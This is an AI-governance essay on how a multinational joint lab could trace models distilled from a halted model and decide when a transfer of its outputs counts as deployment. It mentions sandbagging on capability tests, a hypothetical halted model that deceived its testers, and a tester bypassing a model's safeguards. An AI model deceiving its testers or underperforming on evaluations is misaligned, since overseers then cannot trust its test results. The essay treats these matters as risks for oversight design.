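*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a lab has to watermark outputs before they leave the lab. If a file has no watermark, members can only look for similarities between the suspect model and the halted one. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that gives both models the same random prompts and checks whether their outputs match more often than those of unrelated models.

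In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) choose the questions more carefully, using multiple-choice questions that the source model consistently gets wrong in a way that unrelated models seldom do. On 40 such questions, a fine-tuned descendant gave the source model's answer 39 times. An unrelated model did so 10 times, about what guessing among four options would produce. Across 770 pairs of models, the test identified 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones.

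A 1% false alarm rate is too high for screening large numbers of models. If members tested 500 public models and five were descendants of the halted model, they would expect to correctly flag four or five and wrongly flag about five others. They would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

Zhang and colleagues tested models related through changes to their weights, such as fine-tuning, and assumed nobody was trying to evade the test. A distilled student can have entirely different weights, so it may resemble its teacher less. It may also resemble a model it never learned from, because both trained on the same web pages. *Asking Back* (2026) treats accidental similarities between models as useful supporting evidence but not as a replacement for a deliberate mark. That seems right for a joint lab, which can mark its model's outputs from the first day.

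### Mixing, rewriting and students of students

Developers rarely train on one teacher's text alone. With the three-token mark, Chang and colleagues' test did no better than chance when at most 10% of the traces were marked. When 75% were marked, it detected more than 90% of students at a false alarm rate of 1%. The student in the earlier compute example, which got 20% of its tokens from the halted teacher, falls between these two levels. Sander and colleagues needed only 1% of the text to be marked when they had the training text, so a joint lab's archive of sent files would help more than a better test.

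Later training on other data also hides the mark in a model's answers, but not in its weights. When Chang and colleagues continued to train their student models on unmarked examples, the share they could detect from the answers fell from about 95% to between 1% and 4%. A test that used the students' weights and the original traces still detected 95% or more. Rewriting the traces before training had a similar effect. The members would therefore learn much more from a right to inspect a suspect model's weights than from a right to query it.

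A lab could also mark the content of a dataset. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) add passages about an invented person or thing, and a model trained on them memorises the false details. Investigators can then ask the model about those details. Such a mark might survive rewording better than a pattern in word choice, but in a chemistry file the lab would have to make sure no invented fact could mislead a user.

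A student's student is even harder to trace. Suppose each generation keeps a tenth of the previous one's bias towards green tokens. If the teacher's text is 65% green, its student's is 51.5% and the next student's is 50.15%. To reach a z-score of 4.2, the test needs about 200 tokens from the teacher, 20,000 from the student and 2 million from the student's student.

The mark may fade much more slowly, but the true rate is unknown because the experiments described here stop at the first student. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), the test flagged 79% to 81% of the text written by students trained on 40,000 marked texts, compared with about 1.4% for students of an unmarked teacher. A mark that strong could well pass to the next student too. Members wouldn't have to rely on the mark surviving if every lab in the chain kept honest lineage records.

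Even a clear positive result shows only that a model trained on marked text. A national lab might have collected that text from the web without knowing its source. Someone could also have forged the mark. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) shows that a model can learn to write text with another model's watermark, and an adversary could use such text to discredit the other model's owner.

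The joint lab could use a different key for each recipient's copy of a file, so that a positive result would show whose copy the student had learned from. It would have to run the teacher again for every copy. For the million chemistry solutions, each extra copy would cost about $44,000 at the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour.

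## Tests for when a transfer is a deployment, and the vote each implies

A lab that could trace every file to the model that wrote it would still have to decide which files need a deployment vote. The US government had a similar argument over the word "export". On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

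The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the new reading novel. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that such a control might cover: the weights, the dangerous content a model can produce, or any access to the running model. A joint lab has more to decide, because it also has to classify datasets and student models. Its members could choose among five definitions of deployment:

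- The access test counts only releasing the halted model's weights or letting outsiders use it.
- The any-output test adds everything the model produces, as soon as it leaves the lab.
- The lasting-ability test adds any transfer that leaves the recipient able to do new tasks without going back to the lab.
- The measured-ability test adds any distilled model that scores above a set level.
- The descent test adds anything made from the halted model, unless the model's contribution is below a set share.

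The access test resembles the export rules on weights, and New York's original law included a form of the measured-ability test. The descent test adapts ideas from nuclear and export law. The any-output and lasting-ability tests are logically possible, but no government has proposed them in this form.

### Access to the model itself

The access test is easy to apply because staff can check whether weights have left the lab and whether an outsider has a login. They don't have to judge what another model might learn from a file. The test also fits what most people mean by deploying a model.

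However, a recipient can get much of a model's ability without access to the model. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that the June order did not stop an American from questioning Fable and forwarding the answers to a foreigner. A joint lab's staff could do the same on a far larger scale by having the halted model write a million worked solutions and then sending out the file.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects an argument Commerce might make, that access to a model amounts to releasing it because users can distil it. The export rule on releases to foreigners inside the US covers a program's human-readable source code but not the object code that a computer runs. Yet engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, although this is slow and difficult. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access a release.

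That is a good answer for a commercial service, where copiers have to get past filters and account bans, but a poor one for a joint lab. The lab makes the training file itself and could include the reasoning traces and logits, so it would have done the difficult part for the recipient.

Members would also need to decide who counts as an outsider. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and a joint lab would have staff from every member state. If members copied that approach, many of the lab's engineers would need permission to use the model they were working on.

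### Everything the model produces

The any-output test leaves the majority little room to argue that a file is harmless. It also covers content that is dangerous in any form. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a detailed plan for a missile guidance system poses the same risk in a leaked document as in a chat window. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions about military equipment. Every model produced information in at least one category that US arms-export rules would probably control. The testers didn't build anything to check whether the information was accurate.

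The test would catch too much harmless material. Just Security warns that blanket restrictions would severely reduce a model's usefulness, and that an expert can take hours to decide whether one piece of information is controlled. At two hours each, reviewing a million chemistry solutions would take about 1,000 people a year.

Members could avoid voting on every item by approving whole classes of output in advance, such as computer-checked proofs, much as Britain and the US exchange lists of approved destinations for nuclear material. But they would then argue about what each class covers, so the test would lose much of its simplicity.

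The any-output test also has a gap. A distilled student model is a new set of weights that a training program produced, so it is not strictly an output of its teacher. A treaty that covered only "outputs" might control a one-page proof but allow a powerful student model out of the lab.

### A lasting ability to do new tasks

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?*, asks whether the thing exported is the weights, the act of running the model or the capability itself. The lasting-ability test is based on the capability. A proof gives the recipient only that proof, but a good set of traces may let them train a model that keeps solving problems after the lab has closed every account. The test treats the traces and a student model trained on them alike, so members gain nothing by asking for one instead of the other.

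Recipients differ in what they can do with a file. A national lab could train a model on a file that a ministry would only consult. Since the ministry could pass on a copy, members should judge the file by the most capable organisation likely to get it.

The lab can also test this by training several existing models on the file before sending it and measuring how much each improves. One run on the million chemistry solutions would cost a few hundred dollars with a small model. The lab needs several models because the same file can help one model far more than another, as in *LIMO*.

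A single finished item can still be dangerous. A method for breaking a widely used cipher might let its owner read new messages for years, even though it wouldn't help train a model. This is arguably a lasting ability to do new tasks, but members shouldn't leave the matter to argument. They could list subjects, such as pathogens and cryptographic attacks, in which sending out any detailed result needs a two-thirds vote, whatever its form.

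### What the student can do

The measured-ability test is attractive because it assesses the model the lab wants to send. A student that cannot do anything dangerous does not become dangerous because its teacher was powerful. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes New York's original clause, which also depended partly on the student's capabilities. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* similarly uses ability to decide which of the company's systems need safeguards. Its "High" level covers systems that could amplify existing routes to severe harm.

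Tests can miss abilities, though. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms, among the problems it is still working on. A student model may also be weak on average but strong in one dangerous subject, and the recipient can train it further.

The lab can reduce these risks by testing the student in each dangerous subject separately, after training it not to refuse and giving it the extra training a recipient would probably try. A low score would then be much more convincing.

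The measured-ability test does not cover datasets, so a member that failed to get a two-thirds vote for a strong student model could ask for the traces instead and train the same model at home.

### Descent from the halted model

The descent test is most useful when the lab doesn't fully understand what is wrong with a model. Suppose the lab halted a model for deceiving its testers. Nobody would know which tests could show whether a student model had picked up the same habit, and experiments on subliminal learning show that traits can pass through unrelated data. The descent test would cover the student without anyone having to predict what it learned.

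But the lab has no agreed way to calculate the halted model's share of the student, because counting weights, tokens or compute gives very different answers. A better test would be whether the developer used the halted model's outputs on purpose. An honestly kept lineage record would show whether they did, and only accidental traces of the halted model's text would be exempt. No one would need to calculate a share, but even a harmless student that had learned very little from the halted model would remain subject to control.

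Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, questions whether Washington is consistent when it calls it fair use for US labs to train on the world's writing but a malicious attack for Chinese labs to train on the outputs of US models. If learning from a text makes a model its descendant, the halted model descends from millions of writers who never had a vote. Members could answer that their rule is a promise to one another about safety, not a claim to own what a student model learns. That answer works for student models the members train themselves, but it would be harder to defend if the rule were applied to an outside developer who never made the promise.

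### Eight transfers under the five tests

The table applies the tests to eight things a joint lab might send out from a halted model. It assumes that the level in the measured-ability test is the score of the best model anyone can download, and that the descent test exempts contributions below 25%.

| Transfer | Access | Any output | Lasting ability | Measured ability | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
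| Checked proof | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Software patch | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, unless it is a small part of a larger program |
| Answering service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bulk reasoning traces | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stored logits | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Student weaker than the best free model | No | Only if the rule names students | Yes | No | Depends on how the lab measures the share |
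| Student stronger than the best free model | No | Only if the rule names students | Yes | Yes | Depends on how the lab measures the share |
| Quantised copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the answering service and the quantised copy count as deployment under all five tests, because every test covers access and weights. Under the access test, the other six can leave the lab without a deployment vote.

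The measured-ability test is the only one that separates the two students by what they can do. The lasting-ability test counts the weaker student as a deployment because it can still answer new questions, even though its owner could download a better model for free. Members could fix this by combining the two tests, so that a student counts only if it adds to what the public already has.

The choice of test matters most for traces and logits, because the lab has already run the teacher model to produce them and the recipient only has to train the student.

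### Why a majority gains by changing the label

Under Forethought's numbers, the US has 52% of the votes and needs another 14.7 points to approve a deployment, or about 31% of the votes the other members hold. It would probably have to offer something in return, such as computing time, a share of the results or limits on how its agencies use the model. If it can call the transfer "research cooperation" instead, it needs no other member's votes and doesn't have to offer anything.

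This incentive exists only for a group with between a half and two thirds of the points. A group with 70 points can pass a deployment anyway, and a group with 45 can't pass the transfer under either label. The incentive is greatest just above a half, where the group would otherwise need the most points from others. Forethought's 52% is therefore close to the worst figure for this problem, whereas at 60 points the US would need only 6.7 from others.

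A minority with more than a third of the votes but less than half has the opposite incentive. It can block a deployment but not an ordinary decision, so it gains by calling an ordinary transfer a deployment. If the members settle disputes about labels by simple majority, the US wins them all. If changing a label takes two thirds, neither side can do it alone, so the treaty's default label will usually stand.

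The June order shows how much power can depend on how one word is read. By treating access as an export, Commerce gained a say over who could use two commercial models. The House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it had none. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the order went beyond the law. Unlike Commerce, which benefited from a broad reading of "export", the majority in a joint lab would benefit from a narrow reading of "deployment". An outvoted member would need somewhere to challenge it.

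Members could give the decision to a small panel that no single state controls and that must rule within a few days. Forethought already suggests an expert committee to decide when a system counts as AGI. Members could also reduce what the majority gains by giving every member government a copy of any transferred file, so that relabelling would no longer give one state an advantage over the others. Sharing copies would be reasonable for a proof, but a bad idea for traces about pathogens.

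### Safety work that needs outputs to leave

A broad definition of deployment can also prevent people from finding out that a model is dangerous. A report that the halted model deceived its testers would probably quote the model, so it would need two thirds of the votes under the any-output test. The US could block the report with its 52 points, and so could other members who together held 33.4 of their 48. A member that wanted the halt to end might block the report to hide the evidence, and a member with a rival project might block evidence that the problem had been fixed.

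Some reports are due too soon for a lab to hold a vote first. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that New York's original Act gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California's default is 15 days. A lab that needed a month to win a deployment vote before reporting would miss both deadlines.

Export law has already caused delays of this kind. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. Sharing a model's outputs with foreign experts who test it for dangerous knowledge can require a licence, and getting one can take a month or more.

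The simplest remedy is a standing exemption for incident reports, safety evidence and outside testing. But a member could then ask for a million traces "for evaluation", so the exemption needs conditions. A size limit would help but wouldn't be enough, since *s1* achieved a large gain with only 1,000 traces. Testers could instead question the model at a secure site, take away scores and short excerpts, and promise not to train on them.

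Just Security recommends a similar system for labs whose foreign employees use powerful internal models. Universities and defence companies already use technology control plans, which combine logs of what people ask, checks on staff, physical security and regular audits. A joint lab would need most of these measures anyway to enforce its halts.

### Whether a deployment vote would restrict speech

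A rule about publishing text may also conflict with freedom of speech, especially in the United States, where half of the project's computing would be. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, which is requiring permission before publication.

The best-known precedent concerns encryption. According to an article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and a district court ruled that the program's source code and the paper were both speech, and that the restriction on the paper was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

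Legal writers disagree about how far the First Amendment protects AI. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law can restrict weights because of what they do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code, which is far more expressive than weights. Another Lawfare article argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech", so any restriction would have to pass the courts' strictest test. Salib, a law professor, takes a middle position, arguing that a model's output has no protected speaker behind it, but that restricting outputs still needs some justification because people have rights to read and to use tools for expression.

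For a joint lab, the free-speech question depends largely on who wants to publish. When the members vote to keep their own dataset private, they decide what their own organisation publishes, and no one loses a right to speak. Staff are a harder case, because under the any-output test a mathematician at the lab might need a two-thirds vote to publish an explanation of the halted model's proof, even one written without AI. The lab could ask staff to agree to a review of their papers when they join. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld an agreement of that kind with a former CIA officer. A rule that also bound American companies or universities that had signed nothing would be much easier to challenge.

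The objection is therefore strong against the any-output test but fairly weak against a rule on bulk traces, logits and students, which people mostly want for their function. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, warns that recent rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate models that anyone can download, so members shouldn't assume that a US law could stop others from republishing a student's weights once they were out.

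Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. For the joint lab, that would mean clear criteria, a short deadline, written reasons for any refusal and an independent body to hear appeals. These protections would also help an ally that had lost a vote.

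### Comparing a student with what is already public

A student model that is weaker than a model anyone can download adds little danger. Export law has a similar concept, foreign availability, which lets the Commerce Department relax controls on an item if buyers can get something comparable abroad. Just Security argues that the government should consider foreign availability for AI, but notes that the existing provisions work item by item, while a model can produce controlled information in many fields.

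People can disagree about the comparison even when they look at the same test. Before the June order, a tester had found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein, the government's side described the result as close to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said the result exposed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. Members of a joint lab should agree on the tests and the comparison models before anyone asks for a transfer.

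They would also need enough questions. Suppose a student scores 68% and the best free model 70% on different sets of 200 questions. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it tends to vary by chance, is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 4.6 points, so a two-point gap is little evidence that the student is weaker. Reliably showing a three-point gap could take around 1,800 questions per model, though fewer if both models answer the same ones.

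The comparison should use models whose weights the public can download, because a commercial service can disappear, as Fable did for 18 days in June. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, so the baseline can rise but never fall. It can also rise suddenly. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release of Kimi K3 compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle.

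A transfer can therefore stop being a deployment even if the student doesn't change. If the student scores 70 and the best free model scores 60 but gains two points a month, the student loses its lead in five months. Allowing the transfer then seems right, because blocking it would protect hardly anyone. The shrinking lead also gives an impatient member a reason to wait, and waiting may be the easiest way to settle a dispute.

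However, a lab could abuse the rising baseline. Suppose a simple majority could publish any student no more than two points above the best free model. Each release could raise the baseline by two points, so after ten releases the lab could have published, without a deployment vote, a student 20 points above the original baseline. To prevent this, the lab would have to leave its own models and their known descendants out of the comparison.

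Outside developers can have a similar effect on one another. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If many developers had such a rule, one careless release could loosen all their standards. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, argue that the US can't stop the spread of leading AI through export controls, so a joint lab should expect the baseline to keep rising. Members could allow for this by updating the comparison only twice a year and by vote, not automatically after each release.

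### Matching the vote to the transfer

So far the choice has been between an ordinary decision and a deployment vote, but international organisations have used many voting rules. According to *Lit review of some international organisations*, early organisations required unanimity, technical unions began using majority voting in the 19th and early 20th centuries, and the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank started with weighted votes.

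A joint lab could add a third procedure, notice with a right to object. The lab would tell every member what it planned to send, who would receive it and what the test results were. The transfer would go ahead after 14 days unless, say, three founding members objected, in which case it would need two thirds of the votes.

If one founder's objection were enough to force a vote, a country with less than two points could force one on every proof. If an objection needed 15 points, all eight of the smaller founders would have to act together or find other allies. Three average founders hold about 5.6 points. If they objected, the US would need 14.7 of the remaining 42.4 points, or about a third. If the treaty also required the agreement of six of the nine founders, as in Forethought's summary, every founder that hadn't objected would have to vote in favour.

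The table shows how each procedure would affect the eight transfers if the lab used it for all of them.

| Transfer | Simple majority | Two thirds | Notice with a right to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked proof | The US can publish it alone, with little at risk | A third of the votes can hold up harmless work | Goes out after 14 days |
| Software patch | Goes out quickly | A security flaw may stay open while members bargain | Goes out after 14 days, unless the lab has an emergency procedure |
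| Answering service | The US can open it and later loosen its filters alone | The US needs 14.7 points from others | Opens by default if members overlook the notice |
| Bulk reasoning traces | The US can send them to its own labs alone | The US needs 14.7 points from others | Three founders can force a vote, if they understand what is in the file |
| Stored logits | The US can send them to its own labs alone | The US needs 14.7 points from others | Three founders can force a vote |
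| Student weaker than the best free model | Other members may never see the test results | Members spend time on a model that adds little | Goes out after 14 days, with its test results |
| Student stronger than the best free model | The US can give it to its own agencies alone | The US needs 14.7 points from others | Three founders can force a vote |
| Quantised copy | Weakens the existing rule on releasing weights | Keeps that rule | Weakens that rule, since silence counts as approval |

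No single procedure suits all eight transfers. A two-thirds vote is the best rule for the answering service, the traces, the logits, the stronger student and the quantised copy, because the lab can't take back what recipients learn or copy. Advance notice is enough for the proof and the weaker student. It would also be enough for most patches, but the lab should be able to send an urgent one to everyone at once and explain afterwards. A simple majority is better kept for decisions the lab can reverse, such as which problems the model works on inside the building.

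In any notice procedure, a country may fail to object because it can't assess the transfer. A small country might not have anyone who can tell an ordinary dataset from one full of useful traces, and 14 days may not be long enough to find an expert. The lab could pay for a few reviewers who work for the smaller members, and could also send every notice to outside testers.

Requiring different votes for different kinds of transfer gives members more classifications to dispute. A member that couldn't get a million solutions through a two-thirds vote might instead request 2,740 a day, each batch as a small finished item, and have them all within a year. The lab should therefore add up everything it sends a recipient from one halted model, and treat the batches as a single transfer once they are together large enough to train on. If the panel is unsure which procedure applies, it could use the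 stricter one until someone has trained a few student models on the file and measured how much they improve.
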